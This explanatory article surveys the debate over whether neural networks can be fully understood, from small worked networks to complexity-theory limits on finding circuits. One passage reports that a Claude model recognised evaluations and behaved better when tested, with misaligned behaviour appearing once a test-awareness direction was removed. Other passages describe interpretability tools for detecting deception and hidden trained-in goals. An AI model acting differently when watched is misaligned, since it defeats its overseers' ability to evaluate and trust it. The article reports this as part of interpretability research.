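# Can neural networks be fully understood? The debate over whether they are more like programs or brains

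## What a trained network is and what it would mean to understand it fully

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple steps. The input may represent the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and the output the odds that the photograph shows a cat. Or the input may represent the words of a question, and the output the odds of each word that could come next. Neural networks do machine translation and image search, and they are the core of the large language models behind chatbots. An automatic procedure called training, not a person, sets the rules by which a network reaches its answers, so people who want to know how the finished network works have to investigate it.

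Researchers disagree about how fully a trained network can be understood. In the program view, a network contains definite algorithms that an investigator can recover part by part, much as an engineer can recover the source code of a compiled program. In the brain view, a network spreads each of its functions over many parts, as brains seem to do, and resists a complete part-by-part account. The dispute centres on mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by its parts and how they interact. Researchers disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the word "understand" for quite different achievements.

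### How a network computes

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a fixed number together, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common function leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, is an input to the units of the next layer. Researchers call the weights "parameters", and usually include the fixed numbers in that term.

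A very small network shows the whole process. Two switches, x₁ and x₂, are each on (1) or off (0), and the output y should be 1 when exactly one of them is on. Two units in a middle layer are enough:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

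The first unit counts the switches that are on. The second outputs zero unless both are on, in which case its weight of −2 cancels the count. The task would be impossible without the nonlinear step, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, and one that gives 1 for each switch alone and 0 for neither must give 2 for both.

The networks in practical use are vastly larger and have a few extra components, but the arithmetic is otherwise much the same. Most language models use a design called the transformer, in which components called attention heads bring information from earlier words into the calculation at the current word.

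### Training and programming

A programmer would solve the switch problem in two lines of code. The first adds the switches to get a variable called `count`, and the second returns 1 if `count` equals 1. Anyone who reads the program later can see from the variable's name what it is for.

Training starts instead from random weights. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose all the weights above are already correct except the one on h₂ in the last line, which is −1. With both switches on, the output is 2 − 1 = 1 when it should be 0. If w is the wrong weight, the squared error is (2 + w)², which is now 1 and has a slope of 2. A step of one tenth of the slope lowers w to −1.2 and the squared error to 0.64. Twenty such steps bring w to about −1.99. Real training adjusts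 all the weights at once, over enormous numbers of examples.

The procedure does not name h₁ or require it to stand for anything a person would recognise. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but training produces millions of weights. The philosophers Kästner and Crook conclude in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that once such systems grow complex enough, researchers do better to study them as biologists study organisms than to treat them merely as technical artefacts. This is advice about method, and it does not settle whether a network will turn out to have a program inside it.

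### Levels and parts

Two older ideas about complex systems recur throughout the debate. The first comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. He argued in 1982 that an information-processing machine needs to be described on three levels: what it computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and what physical form it takes. The University of Edinburgh teaching notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* explain his example of a cash register. The top level is the theory of addition. The middle level is a method, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the wires and transistors.

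Knowledge of one level does not give the others. A second network for the switch problem makes this plain:

- g₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- g₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y = g₁ + g₂

The second network gives the same four answers as the first, so the two match at the top level. Their algorithms differ because the first counts and then corrects, while the second compares. If we replace the switches with dials and set both to one half, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Someone who had seen only the four original cases could not have predicted this, which is a large part of why researchers care about algorithms.

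Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place a trained network's multiplications by weights at the bottom level, along with the chips that carry them out, and say that researchers know essentially everything formal there is to know about that level. Researchers still lack knowledge of the upper two levels, which may not be equally hard to understand. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that an explanation can stay stable at a higher level of description while the individual components beneath it change.

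The second idea is near-decomposability, a property that makes it possible to study a complex system in parts. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, described it in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). In a nearly decomposable system, interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. Each part therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Simon illustrates this with heat flowing between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building.

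In a small example, four cubicles stand in a row, two to a room, and heat passes 100 times as easily between cubicles in the same room as through the wall between the rooms. Temperatures within each room then even out about 200 times as fast as temperatures between the rooms. Someone studying the first room can ignore the second for a while, and later needs only its average temperature. If heat passes equally easily between all neighboring cubicles, the slowest temperature difference to fade lasts only three to six times as long as the others, and a room is no longer a useful unit of study.

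Simon also considered complex systems that lack this layered structure. According to notes on *The Architecture of Complexity*, he thought they might be largely beyond our understanding, because analysing them would mean tracking more interactions among their elementary parts than we can remember or compute. The brain view can be read as the suspicion that trained networks are, at least partly, systems of this sort.

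A network's wiring diagram does not show whether the network divides into distinct parts. In the simplest designs, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, so two layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them and no visible boundaries. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not divide naturally into single units, attention heads or layers, since one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Better parts may exist, perhaps as patterns across many units. If they do, the next question is how strongly they interact.

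### Five senses of "fully understood"

Researchers use at least five standards for judging whether a neural network has been understood, and they have not agreed on one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that mechanistic interpretability does not yet have a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

The least demanding standard for full understanding is a complete record of every weight and of every activation on any input. Anyone with the file of weights already has this. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, measurements of a network are exact, experiments repeat perfectly, and an investigator can alter any number at any point. No neuroscientist has anything close to that for a human brain. Lillicrap and Kording grant that the record is in a sense a complete description, but they say nobody they know feels that it lets them grasp how a network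 tells a cat from a dog.

Predicting what a network will do without running it is much more demanding, because the output has to be deduced from the mechanism. This is easy for the first switch network. Once x₁ + x₂ passes 1, the output equals 2 minus the sum, so it must turn negative when the sum passes 2. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as knowledge of the mechanisms that lets a person predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal such as finer control. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has formally defined a version of the idea.

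Others take full understanding to mean a short account that one person can hold in mind. Lillicrap and Kording treat compactness as a condition of meaningful understanding, at least so far. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. For Go, they expect the list of rules to be very long, with the remaining rules still mattering a good deal however many a player has already written down. They explain this by saying that much of what a capable system has to store is particular facts that don't follow from any principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A telephone directory is an extreme case, because each entry is clear but the whole can't be summarized.

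Software engineers usually settle for a fourth standard, being able to answer any particular question given time and tools. No one holds a whole operating system in their head, but an engineer with the source code can generally find out why it crashed. Kästner and Crook describe a similar case in CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text. When someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers traced the error to units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook use the case to argue for studying the organisation of the whole system, but it also shows that researchers can answer one question well while most of a network remains unexplained.

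The strictest standard is an account of what every part of the network does, with nothing left unexplained. Barez and colleagues call the pursuit of this standard "ambitious interpretability" and report that current tools fall far short of it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) likewise finds that most research so far covers only fragments of the goal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, so an account of the counting network would fail as an explanation of the comparing one. Showing that removing a part changes the network's behaviour is also not enough, because, as Hu and colleagues stress, several different explanations of what the part does can fit the same change.

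"Every part" may not have a single meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that complex systems have no single correct division into parts, since biologists find mechanisms nested within mechanisms and which level matters depends on the question. "Nothing left over" also requires deciding how much error to allow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that people always interpret a network at some chosen scale of precision. An account that leaves one per cent of the behaviour unexplained may be enough for steering a chatbot but useless for a safety guarantee.

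A system can be understood in one of these senses without being understood in the others. Nobody has a record of all the molecules in a sealed bottle of gas, or can say where a particular molecule will be in a minute, but a one-line law relates the gas's pressure to its volume and temperature and predicts very well. Physicists have a short account of the gas and good predictions without a complete record. For a large trained network, researchers have the complete record but lack a short account and good predictions.

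Some neuroscientists hope to find a middle-level description of the brain, like the one we have for gases. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that one exists for complicated tasks, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces that go back to the animal's birth. This is an objection to short accounts but not to the engineer's standard, since you can still look up any number in a directory with a million unique entries. So researchers who say that no short account of a language model exists and those who say that any given question about it can be answered may both be right.

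### In principle and in practice

Understanding something can be impossible in practice, because it would take too many people too long with present methods, or impossible in principle, because no amount of time and tooling would help. Barez and colleagues put the field's present shortcomings, such as incomplete explanations and poor scaling to large models, in the practical class, calling them "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". This is a judgement by people who work on the problem, and they offer no proof. Lillicrap and Kording thought that understanding a network trained on a complex task might be impossible, and suggested that researchers start looking for ways to prove it. An intermediate possibility is that a short account of a network could exist but take longer to find than any computer could run.

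Whether a network can be fully understood also depends on who is trying to understand it. A person reading one weight per second would need more than 31,000 years to read a trillion weights, while a computer can scan them in well under an hour. Many statements about what "we" cannot grasp are about the unaided human mind, and may not apply to a team with good software or to another AI system. Lillicrap and Kording allow for the possibility that humans can never understand a trained network but some more capable investigator can.

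Ayonrinde and Jaburi examine what would have to be true for humans to understand a network. Some of the concepts that its computation relies on may have no human equivalent. A good explanation could teach people many of these. The obstacle would be what they call alien concepts, which no explanation could translate into human terms. Their "principle of explanatory optimism" is the conjecture that humans with enough time, memory aids and other tools could understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence within some class of complexity, which is still to be defined. In a weaker version, humans could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider even the weaker version essential to the field. They give no argument that the conjecture is true, and ask others to make it precise and then prove or refute it.

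## Two views of trained networks and what each predicts

The program view centers on a comparison between studying a trained network and reverse engineering software. Companies usually distribute software as a binary, a file of machine instructions without the programmer's variable names and comments. An engineer who has only the binary can reverse engineer it, working backwards to something like the original code. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines mechanistic interpretability by analogy with this process. Supporters of the brain view think the analogy is wrong because nobody wrote a program for an investigator to recover.

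### The network as a compiled program

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and one of the first people to work on the problem systematically, compares a trained network to a compiled program in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). In his comparison, the weights correspond to the program's instructions, the architecture to the processor that runs them, and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. A feature, a property of the input that the network represents, corresponds to a variable.

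Olah's argument starts from the number of possible inputs. Nobody can understand a large network by listing what it does in every case, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the size of the input. The counting network for two switches shows a way round this. If we connect 100 switches to the same two middle units and n of them are on, the units compute

- h₁ = max(0, n)
- h₂ = max(0, n − 1)
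- y = h₁ − 2h₂

The output is 1 only when exactly one switch is on. There are about 10³⁰ settings of the switches, far too many to test, but the network has only 202 weights. Anyone who has worked out that h₁ counts the switches that are on and h₂ counts those beyond the first can deduce the output for every setting. Olah thinks programmers can understand large programs for the same reason, since code compactly describes what happens on an enormous number of inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description, even if there are hundreds of billions of them.

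The same example shows why he cares so much about variables. The weight of −2 in the last line is meaningless to a reader who doesn't know what h₂ stands for. Reverse engineers also have to find where in memory each variable is, which may not be obvious. Suppose one unit in a network holds a + b and another holds a − b, where a is the number of cats in a picture and b the number of cars. Half the sum of the two units is a and half their difference is b, so both variables are present as directions, or weighted combinations of units, even though neither unit stands for cats or for cars. Olah expects features to line up with single units fairly often, because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. When they don't, the investigator has to find the right directions.

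He considers modules less important than meaningful variables, because he thinks modules only make a program easier to understand, while no one could understand it at all without meaningful variables. This differs from Simon's idea of near-decomposability, in which a system becomes manageable because its parts interact weakly. The program view could still hold if everything in a network turned out to affect everything else, as long as the values that pass between the parts have meanings.

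Two years before that essay, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had stated the view in *Zoom In* as three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

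The best evidence from Olah and colleagues came from units that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Each unit responds to curves at one orientation. When the researchers rotated a picture that excited one of these units, its response weakened and the unit for the next orientation responded instead. They then looked at the weights feeding into a unit from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The positive weights formed a curve when laid out on a grid, so the unit was detecting short pieces of curve along the path of a longer one. The researchers then set all the weights by hand to follow this explanation, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. This would be a strong test of a decompiled routine, but they also reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

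Other units were harder to interpret. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a unit with five unrelated meanings feeds another unit with five, the single weight between them has to serve for 25 connections between meanings. The researchers also found a unit that detected cars cleanly, but the next layer spread its signal over several units that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition, and suggested that it benefits a network by letting it store more features than it has units. On the program view, superposition is an awkward memory layout that better tools should be able to untangle. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes it as the challenge his team was trying to resolve to lay a foundation for the rest of the field.

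The evidence for universality was weaker, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, recur in several image networks. They thought their programme could continue even if universality were false, but researchers would then have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch.

### The network as a complex system

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott argue for the brain view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They describe large networks as complex systems, like the weather, living things and minds. In such systems, huge numbers of components affect one another through weak, nonlinear connections, and emergent properties appear only when enough components interact. Meteorologists therefore study fronts and pressure systems rather than individual molecules.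 Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise begin with large-scale patterns.

Weak connections would make a network hard to explain. Suppose 1,000 units contribute about equally to a decision. An explanation that names the ten largest contributions covers about 1 per cent of the total. If each unit's effect also depends on what the others are doing, there are 499,500 pairs to examine, and larger groups after that. An investigator could understand each step but could not point to a small set of units as the mechanism.

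Hendrycks and Hiscott next argue from tacit knowledge, which is what people know how to do but can't put into words. A driver often can't say why they picked one parking space over the one beside it, because too many small influences shaped the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a network of similar complexity. But a driver's inability to explain the choice doesn't limit what an outside investigator can find, and researchers study a network from outside, where they can see all its numbers.

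The argument from edge cases is harder to answer. A summary keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, but a capable network may owe much of its ability to those exceptions, and its dangerous mistakes may occur there too. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago. They also doubt that a paragraph could sum up a file of several terabytes. Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, so both sides agree that a short explanation of a whole model is unlikely. They disagree about whether a long one would consist of reusable parts or endless special cases.

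Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2021, researchers studying the language model BERT found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron, but the pattern vanished in another collection of sentences. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task. The parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Both results fit the brain view, but they also fit the program view if the researchers mistook a unit with several meanings for a variable or found only some of the relevant code. The essay's criticism of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a decision, has less bearing on the dispute because such maps do not describe a mechanism.

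The essay's last piece of evidence is that models often keep most of their overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the organisation of the components matters more than any component alone, and they recommend representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many units. But robustness to damage is not unique to brains. A computer that keeps two copies of every file also survives the loss of a disk, and it still runs definite programs.

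### Grown, but open to dissection

Many researchers hold a position between these two and tend to describe it in biological terms. Olah is one of them, although he also worked out the comparison with compiled programs. *Zoom In* proposed a "cellular biology of deep learning", and *The limited upside of interpretability* quotes him saying that "the elegance of ML is the elegance of biology". That essay uses the remark to argue that living systems are the best guide to what large networks are like, and it is pessimistic about how much interpretability can achieve. Olah sees the same likeness as a reason to examine networks closely.

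The two comparisons are compatible. Evolution produced the heart without a plan, and no one can say what every cell in it does. But the heart has chambers and valves with recognisable jobs, and anatomists found them by dissection. A trained network might similarly contain recognisable mechanisms that no one designed, surrounded by much untidy detail.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, borrows Olah's phrase that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares training to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species and the trellis but not the exact shape. He also gives examples of researchers working out how a model reached its answer. In one, a user asked an Anthropic model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers traced a path from a feature for Dallas to one for Texas, which combined with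 a feature for "capital" to produce Austin.

Amodei acknowledges that researchers have seen little of the anatomy. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, researchers had catalogued at most about 3 per cent of the concepts, and had yet to catalogue most of the circuits that connect them. This need not trouble someone who holds the biological position, because an anatomist can answer many questions about the heart without an account of every cell.

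### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

Amodei's essay set a practical target, an "MRI for AI" that would reveal a wide range of faults in a model, such as a tendency to deceive. He would "bet strongly" on having one within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's nearer goal was to use interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied a few weeks later that an MRI scanner shows blood flow through regions of the brain and cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron. They thought Amodei's metaphor favoured their large-scale approach. Such a scan would fall well short of a complete account of the model, but Amodei did not claim that diagnosis requires one.

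Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025 that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models fully. He thought that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would be a real help, provided that other safety techniques filled the gaps. On 1 December he and his colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the whole team had turned away from complete reverse engineering.

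Some of their reasons were technical. Superposition was proving hard to undo, especially where a feature is spread over several layers. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features, left an error that showed no sign of going away. When researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts could compensate, an effect called self-repair, which made the results hard to interpret. The algorithm to be explained was also growing. It now extends over many runs of the network, because a modern model may write thousands of words of reasoning and call on outside software before it answers.

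The team's other reason was that partial understanding had proved useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct its developers did not intend, it found a rate of 0 per cent. But the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic researchers then subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They did this while understanding very little about how the rest of the model worked. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the direction might itself contain concepts that cause bad behaviour, but does not think this happened.

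The team now judges its research by "proxy tasks", such as uncovering a goal that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model. In their post, Nanda and his colleagues accept that this is giving up "in a strictly technical sense", but they do not claim that complete reverse engineering is impossible, and they want some people to continue with it. In a footnote, they describe a network as containing some legible structure that drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Researchers have made progress on the legible structure but little on the tail. This picture is close to the biological position, and also to what Olah and colleagues saw in 2020, when the main weights of the curve detectors made sense but many small ones did not.

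Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the old goal four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by having it print messages, each giving a small and perhaps misleading clue. He likens mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. He adds that a method is more likely to keep working on future AI systems if researchers know why it works on present ones.

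Gao also thinks the ambitious goal makes progress measurable. One test is to replace a network's activations with the values an explanation predicts and see whether the network still performs as well. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far. Gao sees this as room for improvement, and points to his team's recent success in finding much smaller circuits in models trained to have few connections. A sceptic could take the zero as a sign that the goal is out of reach, and Gao accepts that full understanding may not be possible.

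A commenter under the post pressed Gao on what "full understanding" could mean. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, the commenter thinks it is unattainable, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than a human head can hold. Gao might mean only that a person could answer any particular question, given plenty of time. The commenter argues that a perfect answer would still require an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, and that this argument would again have to account for all the detail.

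Suppose, for example, that the network with 100 switches has a third middle unit, h₃ = max(0, n − 99), which adds 99h₃ to the output. This unit does nothing unless all 100 switches are on, when it changes the output from −98 to 1. The claim that the network gives 1 only for a single switch is then false, but the only counterexample is one setting in about 10³⁰. Testing would almost certainly miss it. Someone reading the weights would find it, but only if they checked every unit.

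A person can easily do this checking for a network with three middle units, but would have to rely on software for a large model. Programmers often rely on software this way, for instance to search a million lines of code for every place that changes a variable. That search works because code names the variable wherever it is used. In a network, almost any unit may have some influence on any later one, so the software would have to show that a vast number of small influences never add up to anything important. The objection therefore shows that a person couldn't understand a large model without tools, but leaves open whether a person with good tools could.

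The commenter then considers an even weaker goal, which is to find answers that are well supported but not certain. Two obstacles to this are self-repair and "negative heads", attention heads that push against the answer the rest of the model supports. If the ambitious researchers settle for this goal, the commenter sees little reason to distinguish their work from pragmatic research.

Other readers of Gao's post agreed with him. One argued that pragmatic methods are limited because, if developers train a model to remove a warning signal that these methods find, the training may hide the problem instead of fixing it. A mathematician suggested that researchers might find a good mechanistic explanation for each small region of the possible inputs but no single explanation that holds for all of them. The program view would then be right about each region but not about the network as a whole.

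The debate remains unsettled. In a later blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that pragmatic work has to compete with methods that never look inside the model, so the projects that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not anyone has understood anything. The DeepMind team had partly anticipated this objection by choosing some proxy tasks that test understanding, such as finding a hidden goal. In June 2026, supporters of the ambitious goal published a retrospective on a workshop that applied statistical physics to it.

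### Predictions that evidence could test

Much of this dispute is about how to spend research time. Researchers could agree on every fact about networks and still disagree about whether a complete account is worth ten years' work. But the two sides also expect investigators to find different things.

If a network contains a definite algorithm, two teams that study it independently should arrive at equivalent explanations. This prediction is separate from universality, because the counting and comparing networks for two switches solve the same problem in different ways, yet each has one correct explanation. On the brain view, several quite different explanations of a single network might fit the evidence equally well.

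Damaging a network tests the two views less directly. Deleting part of a program's code usually removes a specific function, whereas damaging a system whose functions are widely spread tends to make it slightly worse at many things. Programs can contain backups, so a network's survival after damage supports the brain view only if researchers cannot find a specific backup mechanism that explains it.

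The views also differ on what happens as networks grow. The program view predicts that a larger model will have more code to read, but that better tools or automated investigators can keep up. The brain view predicts that researchers will be able to explain a smaller share of a model's behaviour as it grows, even as broad statistical regularities become easier to see. The entries below are inferences from the arguments above, and not every supporter of a view would accept all of them.

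| | Program view | Biological position | Brain view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable parts | Features have stable meanings, and circuits built from them explain behaviour | Some clear parts, with untidy boundaries and many small influences | Parts have no fixed role apart from the rest of the network |
| Uniqueness of explanations | Independent teams reach equivalent accounts of the same network | Teams agree on the main mechanisms and differ on the remainder | Several incompatible accounts fit equally well |
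| Length of a complete account | Long, but much shorter than the list of weights because parts recur | A usable account of the main structure, with a very long tail of exceptions | Little shorter than the network itself |
| Effects of damage | Specific losses, or compensation by an identifiable backup | Specific losses for some functions, diffuse effects for others | Gradual, widespread decline and diffuse compensation |
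| Progress with scale | Explanations keep pace as tools improve | The main structure stays within reach while the unexplained tail grows | The share explained part by part falls, and large-scale descriptions do better |

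## What mathematics says about the limits of understanding

A mathematical proof could settle part of this disagreement without anyone examining a network. If every accurate account of a large model had to be impossibly long or impossibly hard to find, the view that networks are like programs would lose much of its appeal. Computer scientists have proved results of both kinds, and some sceptics add that the outcome of certain computations cannot be predicted faster than by running them. Most of these results also hold for ordinary software, so they are of limited use in deciding whether networks are more like programs or brains.

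### How short an accurate explanation can be

In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a paragraph of about a kilobyte could sum up terabytes of weights, because of the difference in size. A terabyte of plain English, at six characters to a word, is about 170 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need nearly 1,300 years to finish it, and 40 seconds to finish the kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that if a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, a much simpler and more efficient model would probably have done the same job.

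Nearly all terabyte files are impossible to describe in a paragraph, which seems to support those who doubt that large networks can be fully understood. A kilobyte, about a paragraph of text, is 8,000 binary digits, so there are fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰¹ different texts of that length or less. A terabyte file can take 2 to the power of 8 trillion forms, far too many for each to have its own description. But training does not pick a file at random from all the possible ones, and some terabyte files can be described in a few words, such as one containing only zeros.

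Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, measures length in a way that allows for such cases. The complexity of a function f is the number of binary digits in the shortest program that computes it:

K(f) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = f(x) for every input x }

Here p is a program, |p| is its length, and U is a fixed computer that can run any program. Choosing a different computer changes K(f) by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for the other.

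A network's description can be much shorter than its file. In the counting network with 100 switches, 200 of the 202 weights equal 1. A version with a million switches has 2,000,002 weights, but the same three lines of algebra describe it, and the program only has to state a larger number of switches.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an explanation as a function g that people can understand and that stands in for the model f. Let K be the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, g must give a different answer from f on at least one input. This is because if g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

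The simpler account may be wrong on only one input. In the network with a hidden third unit, that unit changes the output only when all 100 switches are on. An account that leaves it out is shorter and fails on one setting in about 10³⁰. Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can follow and negligible error all at once. The theorem doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because an error that rare is negligible for many purposes, though not where an attacker can choose the input. There is also no general method for calculating K(f). The size of a model's file sets an upper limit on its complexity, but nobody knows how far below that limit its true complexity is.

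Rao also calculates how large an explanation would be if it took the form of a table. The table divides the range of each input into ten parts and records one output for every combination, so 1,000 inputs require 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. Real data often stay close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, and if that surface has ten, the number of entries falls to roughly 10¹⁰. Both figures apply to tables, which are a very wasteful way to explain most functions. For example, a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs needs only 1,000 weights.

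### From tic-tac-toe to Go

Lillicrap and Kording make the argument from length more concrete by comparing how hard different tasks are to compress. Tic-tac-toe is easy, and Go is much harder. They don't say where the brain falls, but they expect any system with broad human abilities to be harder to compress than a Go program, because people can learn Go and do much else. For example, people recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and seem to know more than a megabyte of information about their own language.

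Go is simple by Kolmogorov's measure, however, because a short program could play it perfectly by trying every possible continuation to the end of the game. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably probable games at about 10¹⁶⁰⁰, so the program would never finish, but the measure counts only its length. A network that learned Go only by playing against itself also has a short description, consisting of the rules, the training code and the starting point for its random numbers. Running that code again in exactly the same way would reproduce every weight.

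Nobody would accept either program as an explanation of how the network chooses its moves. A useful explanation must be short and quick to apply, but Kolmogorov complexity measures only length. This also weakens Hendrycks and Hiscott's inference about efficiency, because the shortest description of a model may run much more slowly than the model itself. Networks trained on human text differ because their training recipe includes the text, which may be longer than the weights. Lillicrap and Kording accept that such data resist compression, and would rather explain how networks learn.

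Some of a network's bulk is redundant. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, have millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers cannot readily compress these networks below about 100,000 weights. At four bytes each, that is 400 kilobytes, about the length of a novel. They stress that people understand the compressed networks no better than the originals. Removing repetition from a file can even make it harder to read, as happens when a text file is zipped.

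Large software suggests a better reply to the argument from length. A program with a million lines might be divided into 1,000 modules of 1,000 lines, with ten lines enough to state what each module accepts and returns. An engineer repairing a module that uses five others would have to read 1,050 lines, made up of the module itself and five ten-line summaries. If any line could affect any other, the engineer would have to consider about 500 billion pairs of lines. The summaries are enough only because the program is nearly decomposable, in Simon's sense that its parts interact weakly.

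Even a huge collection of exceptions is manageable if each one stands alone, like the entries in a telephone directory. So the length of a model's description matters less than how much of it an investigator has to read to answer one question, and neither the file size nor K(f) measures that amount.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a network contains a compact mechanism, an investigator still has to find it. Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In a network of 1,000 units, a method that examines every pair takes about 500,000 steps, while one that tries every possible set of units takes about 10³⁰¹. Theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. If any "NP-hard" problem were tractable, thousands of notoriously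 difficult problems would be tractable too. Most experts believe that no NP-hard problem is tractable, though nobody has proved it.

A circuit here is a subset of a network's units and the connections among them. Suppose units A, B and C all have an activation of 1 on some input, and the network outputs "yes" when 2A + B + C is at least 2. Removing a unit sets its activation to zero. Several kinds of circuit then account for the output "yes".

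| Kind of circuit | Definition | Examples here |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Gives the network's answer by itself | All three units; any two of them; A alone |
| Minimal sufficient | Is sufficient, but no smaller set within it is | A alone; B with C |
| Minimum sufficient | Has the fewest units of any sufficient circuit in the network | A alone |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient | Is sufficient, and contains at least one known unit whose removal changes the answer | A with B, where removing A changes the answer |

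Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that finding a minimum sufficient circuit is NP-hard. One of their proofs starts from the puzzle of finding k people in a social network who all know one another, which is known to be NP-hard. They convert the puzzle into a four-layer neural network with one unit for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The network has a sufficient circuit of size k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 exactly when such a group exists. For a group of four, the circuit has 12 units. A fast method for finding minimum sufficient circuits would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

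They also looked at approximate answers. Unless standard conjectures are false, no tractable method can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one, and none can get as close as the user likes in percentage terms. The second result does not by itself rule out a method that always finds a circuit within some fixed multiple of the smallest size, such as twice.

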